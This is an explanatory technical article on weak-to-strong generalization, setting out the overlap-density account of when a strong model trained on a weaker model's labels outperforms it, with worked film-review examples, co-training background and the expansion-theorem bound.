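# Overlap density: choosing weak-to-strong training data that mixes easy and hard patterns

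## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained on a less capable model's labels becomes more accurate at the task than the model that produced them. The less capable model is called the *weak model*, or supervisor, and the more capable one is the *strong model*, or student. The weak model's labels are called *weak labels* ("pseudolabels" in some papers), and many of them may be wrong.

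Overlap density is one proposed explanation of when the effect occurs. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, defined it as the share of a dataset's examples that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use to predict the label, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. They argue that such examples drive the student's gain over its supervisor, and that practitioners should look for data rich in them to increase that gain.

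### The procedure

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of the experiment that Shin and his co-authors follow. It needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and two pretrained language models of different ability. A pretrained model has learned the general regularities of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that then fits it to one task.

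1. Set some examples aside as a test set and split the rest into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the weak model on the first half, using the true labels.
3. Hide the true labels of the second half, run the weak model on it, and keep the predictions as weak labels.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the second half, using only the weak labels.
5. Score both models on the test set against the true labels.

The split matters because the weak model has already seen the answers to the first half, so its labels there would be more accurate than its labels on new examples. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as several that share one question, in the same half. On the language tasks, they stored the weak labels as probabilities, such as "80% positive" instead of "positive".

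EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the experiment with publicly available models. It held back one more slice of data, also with weak labels, to decide when to stop training the student. True labels on that slice would have leaked some information about the right answers into the student's training.

### Small models in place of people

A worry about human supervision motivated the 2023 paper. Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behavior they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its human raters could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so they would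 be weak supervisors of a stronger student.

Nobody could run that experiment directly in 2023, so the team proposed a version where a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system. This version is cheap and quick to run, and because the experimenters have the true labels, they can check how well the large model learned the task.

An older reason to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels is that correct labels cost money. Researchers have spent some fifty years on ways to learn from a lot of data with only a few correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) adds that people able to write correct labels for tasks such as advanced mathematics are becoming scarce.

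### How much of the gap the student closes

A student's accuracy means little by itself. If it scores 78%, that might be close to the best the strong model can do or a long way short of it. So the experimenters fine-tune another copy of the strong model, this time on true labels, and call its accuracy the *strong ceiling*. Burns and colleagues then measure the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which is the share of the distance from the weak model to the ceiling that the student covers:

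$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If a weak model scores 70%, its student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 8 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A student that matches the weak model has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores below the weak model has a negative PGR.

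PGR becomes unstable when the weak model is close to the ceiling, because a small difference in accuracy causes a large difference in the ratio. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because all of its models were nearly perfect on them. Shin and colleagues report plain accuracies instead of PGR, with the weak model and the strong ceiling as reference lines.

The 2023 paper's main finding was that PGR was almost always positive. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were worst on reward modeling, where a model must predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The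 student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which is discouraging because reward modeling is the task closest to the human supervision that the experiments are meant to simulate.

Results on the language datasets improved considerably when the training target mixed the weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no, instead of using the weak label alone. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post that accompanied the paper, placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on those tasks.

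Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their experiments differ from humans supervising superhuman models. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. The strong models had also been pretrained on a great deal of human writing, probably including material close to the test tasks. A superhuman skill would have no such written record, so a weak supervisor might find it harder to draw out. Both differences would make the problem look easier in the 2023 results than it really is.

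Later work has recovered much more of the performance gap in particular settings. In 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 after seven days of refining four published methods on a pair of small Qwen models. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work. The Decoder reported that the results then vanished in production. In the project's technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues still call the task an open research problem.

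### Why the gain is puzzling

Training pushes the student toward its labels, and the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes. A student that fitted them perfectly would repeat all of those mistakes, match the weak model's accuracy and score a PGR of zero. More data would not help, because, as Burns and colleagues point out, simply fitting the weak labels with unlimited examples should lead to perfect imitation. Any gain therefore depends on the student departing from its labels mostly where they are wrong.

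Their measurements suggest that this departure does occur but is easily lost. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, which can be identified only with the true labels, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Students therefore do learn their supervisor's errors, but larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

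The team attributed the result to salience, meaning that a large pretrained model already represents the task well and the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this idea, the labels favor the supervisor's rough heuristics, but the student starts with a stronger prior for the truth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other causes that theorists have proposed: the student's greater capacity, heavier or different regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its data too closely), and stopping the training early.

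These explanations concern the student and how it trains. Most attempts to increase the gain likewise change the training method and keep the dataset fixed. Burns and colleagues tried stronger regularization and loss functions designed for noisy labels, among other things, but found no improvement. EleutherAI tried modified loss functions and let the student relabel its own training data, but none of its changes helped consistently. Some attempts change the data instead. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, trains a small network to predict which weak labels are reliable and discards the rest.

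Shin and colleagues instead ask which examples make it possible for the student to outperform its supervisor, given two models and an ordinary training method.

### Four kinds of example

Their answer starts with a simplified picture of the data. Each example $x$ has an easy part and a hard part, $x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$. Either part may be missing, in which case it is all zeros, so there are four kinds of example. The film reviews below, all from people who disliked the film, show what each kind might look like if the easy pattern were a plain sentiment word and the hard pattern were irony.

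| Kind of example | Review | What the weak model can use | Weak model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only point | "Dreadful from start to finish." | the word "dreadful" | $\varepsilon_1$ (low) |
| Overlap point | "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." | the word "dreadful" | $\varepsilon_1$ (low) |
| Hard-only point | "Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." | nothing | $\varepsilon_2$ (high) |
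| Neither | "Saw it on Tuesday with my brother." | nothing | $\varepsilon_2$ (high) |

These reviews are invented, and irony may not be what separates a real pair of models. The categories also depend on the pair. With a somewhat better weak model, irony might count as an easy pattern, and the third review would move to a different row. Real datasets don't label these categories, so an experimenter has to estimate which one each example belongs to.

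The two error rates have exact definitions. Write $f_{\text{weak}}(x)$ for the weak model's label and $y$ for the true one. Then

$$\varepsilon_1 = P\big(f_{\text{weak}}(x) \neq y \mid x \text{ is an overlap or easy-only point}\big)$$

$$\varepsilon_2 = P\big(f_{\text{weak}}(x) \neq y \mid x \text{ is hard-only or contains neither pattern}\big)$$

Shin and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon_1$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon_2$ because they also assume that the weak model ignores the hard part of the input, so it always gives $[x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$ the same label as $[x_{\text{easy}}, 0]$. It therefore gives every hard-only point the label it would give an input of all zeros. If half of those points are positive and half negative, it gets half of them wrong, which is no better than chance.

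This is a strong simplification. A real weak model presumably picks up a little of the irony some of the time, and difficulty comes in more than two grades, as the paper's own conclusion concedes. It does make the puzzle easier to state, though. For simplicity the paper sets aside the examples with neither pattern. If $p_{\text{easy}}$, $p_{\text{overlap}}$ and $p_{\text{hard}}$ are the shares of the remaining three kinds, a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has an error rate of

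$$(p_{\text{easy}} + p_{\text{overlap}})\,\varepsilon_1 + p_{\text{hard}}\,\varepsilon_2$$

The numbers from the PGR example fit this formula if half of the examples are hard-only, $\varepsilon_1$ is 10% and $\varepsilon_2$ is 50%. The first term is then 5% and the second is 25%, so the weak model's accuracy is 70%. If the student does exactly as well as the weak model on the easy-only and overlap points, its error on the hard-only points must fall from 50% to 34% to reach 78% accuracy overall, and to 10% to reach the ceiling of 90%.

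In this account, the gain comes from the hard-only points, where the weak labels are nearly useless. The student therefore has to learn the hard pattern elsewhere, and Shin and colleagues argue that it does so from the overlap points, which contain that pattern and usually have correct weak labels.

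## How overlap points teach the student what its supervisor cannot do

An overlap review might read, "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." The weak model labels it negative because of the word "dreadful". The student trains on the whole review with that label, so after enough similar reviews it can learn that such jokes also go with negative labels. It can then correctly label a review that contains only the joke, where its supervisor could only guess.

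Shin and colleagues first presented the idea in a poster at a 2024 ICML workshop on data-centric machine learning. In the abstract, they already described the mechanism and announced an algorithm for choosing among data sources.

### What the argument assumes

Shin and colleagues state three main assumptions:

- A1: every input splits into an easy part and a hard part, $x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$.
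- A2: the weak model has no access to the hard part, so $f_{\text{weak}}([x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]) = f_{\text{weak}}([x_{\text{easy}}, 0])$.
- A3: the weak model's error rate is much lower on points with an easy pattern than on points without one, $\varepsilon_1 \ll \varepsilon_2$.

A1 means little by itself, since any list of numbers can be cut in two, and the paper notes that real data need not come divided this way. A2 matters most, because under it the weak model performs at chance on hard-only points when the two classes are equally common. A3 adds that the weak model has learned the easy pattern well.

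The argument also depends on two assumptions that the paper does not quantify. The first is that the strong model can learn the hard pattern even when some training labels are wrong. Shin and colleagues state this assumption and cite earlier work on learning from noisy labels. The second, which they do not spell out, is that the hard pattern means the same thing on overlap points as on hard-only points. If people who write "dreadful" joke differently from people who don't, what the student learns from the first group may be useless on the second.

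### A thousand reviews

Suppose the student's training data consists of 400 easy-only, 300 overlap and 300 hard-only reviews, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$. The weak model's accuracy is then

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.815$$

or 81.5%. To see which of its labels could help the student with irony, simplify the irony to two forms. Mock praise always comes from people who disliked the film, and mock complaint ("It has ruined every other film for me") always comes from people who liked it. The student does not know this in advance. It has to find out by noticing how often each form appears with each label.

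| Kind of review | Number | Weak labels right | Weak labels wrong | What the labels show about irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 400 | 380 | 20 | nothing, because there is no irony |
| Overlap | 300 | 285 | 15 | the correct meaning, 95% of the time |
| Hard-only | 300 | 150 | 150 | nothing, because right and wrong labels cancel out |

All the usable information about irony therefore comes from the 300 overlap points. Another 30,000 hard-only reviews labeled this way would not help, because their labels would still split evenly between the right and the wrong meaning.

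If the student learns the hard pattern completely and otherwise does as well as its supervisor, its accuracy on reviews of the same mix is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 1 = 96.5\%$. If it gets only 80% of the hard-only reviews right, its accuracy is 90.5%. The student may do slightly better than its supervisor on the overlap points, where it can use two patterns and the supervisor can use only one.

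The student doesn't have to learn irony from these reviews, though. On an overlap point, the word "dreadful" is enough to predict the label, so a student could fit the labels without using the joke. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes, for small neural networks, whether a student trained by gradient descent learns the hard pattern anyway.

### Co-training, the forerunner

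The idea of using one part of an example to label another part is much older than large language models. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) tackled the problem of classifying university web pages with few labeled examples. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. With enough labeled examples, either view should be sufficient to recognize a given type of page, such as a course home page. Co-training trains a separate classifier on each view and uses each one to label new pages for the other.

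Their experiment started from 12 labeled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier looked through a pool of 75 unlabeled pages and picked the one it most confidently took for a course page and the three it most confidently took for something else. Those pages, with their new labels, joined the training set for both classifiers. Compared with training on the 12 labeled pages alone, this cut the error rate of the page-text classifier from 12.9% to 6.2%, and that of the two classifiers combined from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%, possibly, they suggested, because links contain so few words. (Always answering "not a course page" gives an error rate of 22%.)

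They also proved a condition under which the method works. Suppose that, among pages with the same true label, the words on a page are independent of the words in the links to it. Then the mistakes of a classifier that uses only page text look like random noise to a learner that uses only the links. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positive examples that the first classifier labels negative, and $\beta$ the share of negative examples that it labels positive. A learner that can cope with random label noise can still reach any desired accuracy, given enough unlabeled examples, as long as

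$$\alpha + \beta < 1$$

The same condition applies to the thousand reviews. If the supervisor's errors on overlap points fall evenly on both classes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05 and add up to 0.1. On the hard-only points, they add up to 1 whether the supervisor guesses at random ($\alpha = \beta = 0.5$) or labels every point positive ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$). In both cases, the labels carry no information about the hard pattern.

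In Blum and Mitchell's model, every example has both views, so every example would count as an overlap point. More importantly, each classifier had access to only one view. The link classifier could not reproduce the page classifier's mistakes because it never received the words that caused them. A strong model, however, can use both the easy and the hard pattern, so it can learn to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

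### When the supervisor's errors are systematic

The table above treats the wrong labels on hard-only points as random. Under a literal reading of A2, the weak model gives every hard-only point the same label, say "positive". The 300 labels still give no information about which form of irony means what, but now every review without a sentiment word is labeled positive. A student flexible enough to treat those reviews separately could use the irony on overlap points, answer "positive" on hard-only points, and repeat all 150 of its supervisor's errors. The error rate $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.5 whether the labels are random or constant, but random errors have no pattern for the student to learn.

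The errors do more damage if they depend on the hard pattern itself. A2 rules this out, but a real weak model could easily behave this way. Mock praise contains words of praise, and a model that takes them at face value will mostly label mock praise positive and mock complaint negative. Suppose it gets 80% of the hard-only reviews wrong. Those reviews then supply 60 labels that match what the irony means and 240 that contradict it. Adding the overlap points brings the count to 345 against 255, so the correct meaning stays ahead. With 100 overlap points instead of 300, the count is 155 against 245, and a student that goes by the majority learns the irony backwards. In general, the correct meaning wins this count when

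$$n_{\text{overlap}}(1 - 2\varepsilon_1) > n_{\text{hard}}(2\varepsilon_2 - 1)$$

where $n_{\text{overlap}}$ and $n_{\text{hard}}$ are the numbers of overlap and hard-only points. If $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero and the hard-only points are merely useless. Above 0.5 they work against the overlap points, and it matters how many there are of each.

Burns and colleagues compared copyable and random errors on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for each question, and trained weak linear classifiers on only some of them. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features, so it could match its supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. It did little better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels considerably more often than those labels were right. The team then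 made new labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. When the team added random flips to a weak classifier's labels, the student averaged out the flips but kept the classifier's systematic errors, so it ended up close to that classifier's own accuracy.

This result fits the overlap account poorly. The supervisor used a subset of the student's features, as A2 describes, and most of the questions presumably had informative features both inside and outside that subset. That would make them overlap points, yet the gain was small. Overlap points make it possible to learn the hard pattern, but a student with thousands of labels and an easy way to copy its supervisor may copy it instead. In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by inserting the weak label into each prompt as somebody's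 opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived bounds that capture a similar intuition: the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Shin and colleagues built their own error bound on this framework. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyzed linear students that learn from several supervisors. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's error rate, even broken down into $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, therefore does not determine how much its student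 will gain.

### A test with artificial data

On real data nobody knows for certain which examples are overlap points. Shin and colleagues therefore also tested the mechanism on artificial data, where they could create each kind of point to order. Every example has 20 easy and 20 hard coordinates, and its label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The coordinates of an example labeled $+1$ are random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose center depends on the kind of point:

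$$\mu_{\text{easy-only}} = [\tilde\mu_{\text{easy}}, 0], \qquad \mu_{\text{hard-only}} = [0, \tilde\mu_{\text{hard}}], \qquad \mu_{\text{overlap}} = [\tilde\mu_{\text{easy}}, \tilde\mu_{\text{hard}}]$$

For the label $-1$ the centers have the opposite sign. The noise around the center has a variance of 5 in every coordinate.

Both models are logistic regressions, which multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, add the results and turn the sum into a probability. The experimenters set all the hard coordinates to zero for the weak model. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only points and added overlap points five at a time, measuring the student's accuracy separately on each kind of test point.

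As the number of overlap points grew, the student gained most over the weak model on hard-only test points, where the weak model does no better than chance. On easy-only points the student started below the weak model and climbed to about the same level. On overlap points it also started below the weak model but finished above it, because it could combine the two patterns. Extra overlap points made little difference to the weak model, as A2 would predict, because without the hard coordinates an overlap point is just another easy-only point.

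Shin and colleagues also trained the student on easy-only points in one run and hard-only points in another, again adding five at a time. Neither produced a gain, because easy-only points contain no information about the hard coordinates and the labels on hard-only points were too noisy to learn from.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but under conditions that favor it. Logistic regression has a single weight for each coordinate, so whatever it learns about the hard coordinates from overlap points applies unchanged to hard-only points. A neural network could treat the two cases differently. The artificial hard-only points also had noise instead of zeros in their easy coordinates, so the weak model's labels on them varied independently of the truth, and the student had no constant label to copy.

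Shin and colleagues plot the student's accuracy against the overlap ratio, and the main text reads as though the student trained on the whole mixture of points. In the appendix, however, they state that it trained only on the overlap points. Raising the ratio therefore enlarged the training set, but overlap points always made up 100% of it. Shin and colleagues attribute the student's low accuracy at the lowest ratios to label noise, but the student also had only a handful of examples from which to learn 40 weights.

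The easy-only and hard-only runs enlarged the training set in the same way but brought no gain on hard-only test points, so size alone cannot account for the result. However, none of the three runs changed the share of overlap points while holding their number fixed.

### Number and share

That gap matters because Shin and colleagues make one claim about the number of overlap points and another about their share. When they set out the mechanism, they argue that the amount of data available for learning the hard pattern is the number of overlap points, whatever the size of the dataset. Overlap density is a share, however, and they also report that the student's improvement tracks the overlap proportion. If the total is fixed, the two claims amount to the same thing. Someone who can afford 10,000 examples and wants as many overlap points as possible should look for the source with the highest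 share. When datasets differ in size, the claims can disagree:

| Dataset | Examples | Overlap points | Overlap density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| B | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| C | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |

If only the number of overlap points matters, A and B are equally good for learning the hard pattern and C is better. If only the share of overlap points matters, A and C are equally good and B is worse.

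Both seem to matter in the film review example, because the number of overlap points determines the strength of the signal and randomly labeled hard-only points add noise. On average, the 300 overlap points put the correct meaning of the irony ahead by 270 labels (285 minus 15). With 300 randomly labeled hard-only reviews, chance typically shifts that lead by about 19 labels in either direction (one standard deviation), which hardly matters. With 9,000, the average lead is still 270, but the typical shift is about 95. A real pattern is much harder to pin down than two forms of irony, so that much noise could drown out the signal from the overlap points.

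Easy-only points add no noise about irony, but they may encourage the student to rely on sentiment words. Shin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated mistakes in detecting overlap points. Once 30% or more of the supposed overlap points were easy-only, the student put too much weight on the easy coordinates and its accuracy dropped.

### Three regimes

Shin and colleagues expect a student's results to fall into one of three regimes:

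- Low overlap: there are too few overlap points, or the method for finding them makes too many mistakes, and the student does worse than the weak model.
- Medium overlap: there are enough overlap points, found with moderate accuracy, for the student to match the weak model or do slightly better.
- High overlap: there are plenty of overlap points, found with few mistakes, and the student approaches the strong ceiling.

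The low regime is the least obvious of these, since a student that merely copied its supervisor would do as well as the supervisor. The authors suggest that a student with very few overlap points may fail to learn the hard pattern and also lose some accuracy on easy patterns. A simpler cause, the size of the training set, may also contribute. As the authors note, if most of the training set must be overlap points, a dataset with few of them allows only a small training set, and that is a handicap whatever the set contains.

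The paper's accounts of the middle regime do not quite agree. On the artificial data, the student improves dramatically in this regime, but on real datasets the paper describes the student's accuracy as close to the weak model's. The paper also gives no number or share of overlap points at which one regime ends and the next begins, and it defines each regime partly by how well the student does. Someone with a new dataset would therefore have to train the student to find out which regime the dataset is in.

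## What the expansion theorem proves about overlap

Shin and colleagues support the overlap account with a theorem about how a trained student labels hard-only points. If the student gives similar examples the same label, and overlap points are similar enough to the hard-only points the weak model got wrong, then the student must get many of those hard-only points right. The definitions and most of the proof come from the framework that Lang and colleagues published earlier in 2024.

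### Neighborhoods and robustness

The framework uses a *neighborhood function* $\mathcal{N}$ to specify which examples are similar. It assigns each example $x$ a set of neighbors, $\mathcal{N}(x)$. Any choice of neighbors is allowed, provided that whenever $x'$ is a neighbor of $x$, $x$ is also a neighbor of $x'$. For text, Lang and colleagues suggest using the fluent paraphrases of $x$, or all the examples whose internal representation in some model is close to that of $x$. For the film reviews, suppose two reviews are neighbors if they contain the same joke. "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." is then a neighbor of the same review without the word "dreadful".

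A classifier $f$ is *robust* at $x$ if it gives most neighbors of $x$ the same label as $x$ itself. To make this exact, let

$$r(f, x) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big)$$

be the chance that a random neighbor gets a different label. The classifier is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if $r(f,x) \le \eta$. With $\eta = 0$, every single neighbor must get the same label, which is a lot to ask of a neural network. Most earlier theories of this type required it. Lang and colleagues also allow a larger $\eta$, so it is enough for the student to be consistent on average. If it gives a random example and a random neighbor different labels 2% of the time, for instance, it can fail to be 0.1-robust on at most $0.02/0.1 = 20\%$ of examples.

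### Expansion

*Expansion* means that every large enough part of one set of examples has many neighbors in another set. Formally, a distribution satisfies $(c,q)$-expansion on the sets $(A, B)$ if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U \mid B) > q$ also has

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

Here $P(U \mid B)$ is the fraction of $B$ that lies in $U$, and $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the set of all neighbors of points in $U$. In the overlap theorem, $B$ is the set of overlap points with correct weak labels, and $A$ is the set of hard-only points with wrong weak labels.

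Suppose the reviews contain four jokes, and each joke accounts for a quarter of $A$ and a quarter of $B$. If $U$ is the set of overlap reviews with any two of the jokes, it makes up half of $B$ and its neighbors make up half of $A$, so the ratio is 1. Other choices of $U$ give a ratio of at least 1, so $c$, the smallest ratio, is 1. Now suppose the insomnia joke appears in half of the overlap reviews but only 10% of the mislabeled hard-only reviews, while the other three jokes split the rest of each set equally. If $U$ is the set of overlap reviews with the insomnia joke, the ratio is $0.1/0.5$, and $c$ falls to 0.2. So $c$ depends on how well the hard patterns in the overlap points match the ones the student must learn for other points.

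The expansion condition applies only to subsets that make up more than a fraction $q$ of $B$. With $q = 0.5$, the insomnia reviews alone are excluded because they are not more than half of $B$. The worst remaining subset combines them with all the reviews that have one other joke. Its ratio is $0.4/0.667$, so $c$ rises to 0.6. But a larger $q$ requires the student to agree with the weak labels and be robust on a larger share of the overlap points.

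Both $c$ and robustness depend on the choice of neighborhoods. If each example's only neighbor is itself, every classifier is perfectly robust, but overlap points have no hard-only neighbors and $c$ is 0. If all examples with the same true label are neighbors, $c$ is 1, but a perfectly robust student must give every example in a class the same label, so assuming perfect robustness comes close to assuming that the student has learned the task. The theorem is useful only if some choice between these extremes gives both a large $c$ and a robust student.

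### Correcting wrong labels and reaching unlabeled points

Lang and colleagues prove one kind of result for examples with weak labels, some of which are wrong, and another for examples the supervisor did not label.

Write $\text{err}(f, g \mid A)$ for the share of points in $A$ on which $f$ and $g$ give different labels. Let $S_i$ be the weakly labeled examples whose true label is $i$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of them that the supervisor got wrong. Without further assumptions, the student's error can be as high as $\text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i) + \alpha$, because its disagreements with the supervisor may all be new mistakes. If the correctly labeled examples expand to the mislabeled ones, and the student agrees with enough of the weak labels, the bound improves to

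$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ not robust} \mid S_i)$$

Suppose 20% of the weak labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 20% of all the weak labels, $c$ is 0.9, and the student is robust everywhere. Without expansion, the upper bound on the student's error is 0.4. With expansion, it is $0.2 + 0.2 \times (1 - 1.35) = 0.13$, so the student must be more accurate than the weak labels.

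A robust student that agrees with nearly all of its weak labels cannot be wrong on many unlabeled points. If it were, it would also be wrong on their labeled neighbors, and it would disagree with those neighbors' weak labels wherever the labels are correct.

Blum and Mitchell's co-training, with one classifier for a web page's text and one for the links to it, is a special case. Treat two pages as neighbors if they have the same links. The link classifier then gives all neighbors the same label, since it uses nothing else. If the text and links are independent among pages of the same class, Lang and colleagues show that $c = 1$ and $q = 0$. With the link classifier as the student, its error is then at most

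$$\frac{\text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i) - \alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 26% of all labels, this is $0.06/0.6 = 10\%$. Robustness holds automatically here, but it is a separate assumption for a strong model that can use both the easy and the hard pattern.

### The theorem for overlap points

Shin and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own categories. In words, their Theorem 4.1 makes the student's error rate on hard-only points small when three things hold: correctly labeled overlap points expand to mislabeled hard-only points, the student agrees with the weak labels on those overlap points, and it is robust there. With $S_i^{\text{good}}$ for the examples of class $i$ that have correct weak labels, the bound is

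$$\text{err}(f, y \mid S_i \cap D_{\text{hard only}}) \le d + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,v$$

where

$$d = \text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i \cap D_{\text{hard only}})$$

$$v = 1 - \text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i^{\text{good}} \cap D_{\text{overlap}}) - P(f \text{ not } \eta\text{-robust} \mid S_i^{\text{good}} \cap D_{\text{overlap}})$$

This report adds the shorthand $d$ for the share of hard-only points on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and $v$ for a lower bound on the share of correctly labeled overlap points on which the student both agrees with the label and is robust.

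The formal version, Theorem D.1 in the appendix, is more careful in several ways:

- Only subsets that some possible student could produce, by being right and robust on exactly those points, have to expand.
- If $\eta$ is above zero, the theorem needs *robust expansion*, meaning that the neighborhoods must stay large even after removing a fraction $\eta$ of the connections between neighbors.
- Among all overlap points of the class, the student may disagree with the weak label or fail to be robust on at most $1 - q - \varepsilon_1$.

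The setup also defines $\varepsilon_2$ separately for each class and assumes it is at most 0.5. This condition fails if assumption A2 is read literally. If the weak model labels every hard-only review positive, its error rate is 0 on the positive reviews and 1 on the negative ones. The argument for the inequality still works in that case, but the theorem as written does not cover it.

The proof has five main steps.

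1. On a share of at least $v$ of the correctly labeled overlap points, the student agrees with the label and is robust. Because those labels are correct, the student is right there. The condition on agreement and robustness makes this set large enough to expand.
2. By expansion, the neighbors of these points make up at least a share $cv$ of the mislabeled hard-only points.
3. The student is robust, so it gives those neighbors the same label. They belong to the same class, so that label is correct. (If $\eta$ is above zero, a few neighbors may get a different label, and robust expansion ensures that enough of them remain.)
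4. The weak labels on these neighbors are wrong, so the student disagrees with them. These corrections make up at least $cv\varepsilon_2$ of all hard-only points.
5. At most $\varepsilon_2 - cv\varepsilon_2$ of the hard-only points still have an uncorrected wrong label. The student's other disagreements, at most $d - cv\varepsilon_2$, may all be new mistakes. Adding the two gives the bound.

The factor of 2 comes from the last step, because each correction removes one of the supervisor's errors and also accounts for one disagreement that might otherwise have been a new error.

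### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose the weak model gets 40% of the hard-only points wrong, so $\varepsilon_2 = 0.4$.

| Expansion $c$ | Agreement and robustness on overlap points, $v$ | Disagreement on hard-only points, $d$ | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

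In the top row, the calculation is $0.36 + 0.4 - 0.72 = 0.04$. The student must correct at least 90% of the wrong labels, which means correcting the labels on at least 36% of the hard-only points. It disagrees with the weak labels on exactly 36% of these points, so every disagreement is a correction, and it is wrong on only 4%. When $c$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.12, the student corrects the labels on 12% of the points and is wrong on 28%.

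These two rows are the best results the theorem can give for each value of $c$. The disagreement $d$ cannot be lower than $cv\varepsilon_2$, because every correction is a disagreement, and the theorem counts any disagreement above that minimum as a possible new mistake. Once $d$ reaches twice the minimum, the bound equals $\varepsilon_2$ and no longer guarantees any improvement. In the bottom row, the bound is higher than the weak model's own error rate.

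The weak model's error rate on easy patterns, $\varepsilon_1$, affects only the condition that the student must meet for the theorem to apply. It does not appear in the bound.

### Why a robust student cannot copy

A student that copies every weak label has $d = 0$. If it were also robust on all the overlap points, with $c = 0.9$, the bound would be $0.4 - 0.72 = -0.32$. An error rate cannot be negative, so such a student cannot exist.

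To see why, suppose the weak model labels the film review "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." negative and the joke on its own positive. A student that copies both labels changes its answer when the word "dreadful" is removed, even though the two reviews are neighbors. In general, a student that copies every weak label is not robust on at least a share $1 - q$ of the correctly labeled overlap points. If $q$ is 0, then $v$ is 0 and the bound is 0.4, the supervisor's error rate.

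The theorem assumes that the student is robust, and this assumption rules out the student copying its supervisor's errors. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training on weak labels will produce a robust student. For example, when Burns and colleagues trained linear students on SciQ, the students largely kept their supervisors' systematic errors.

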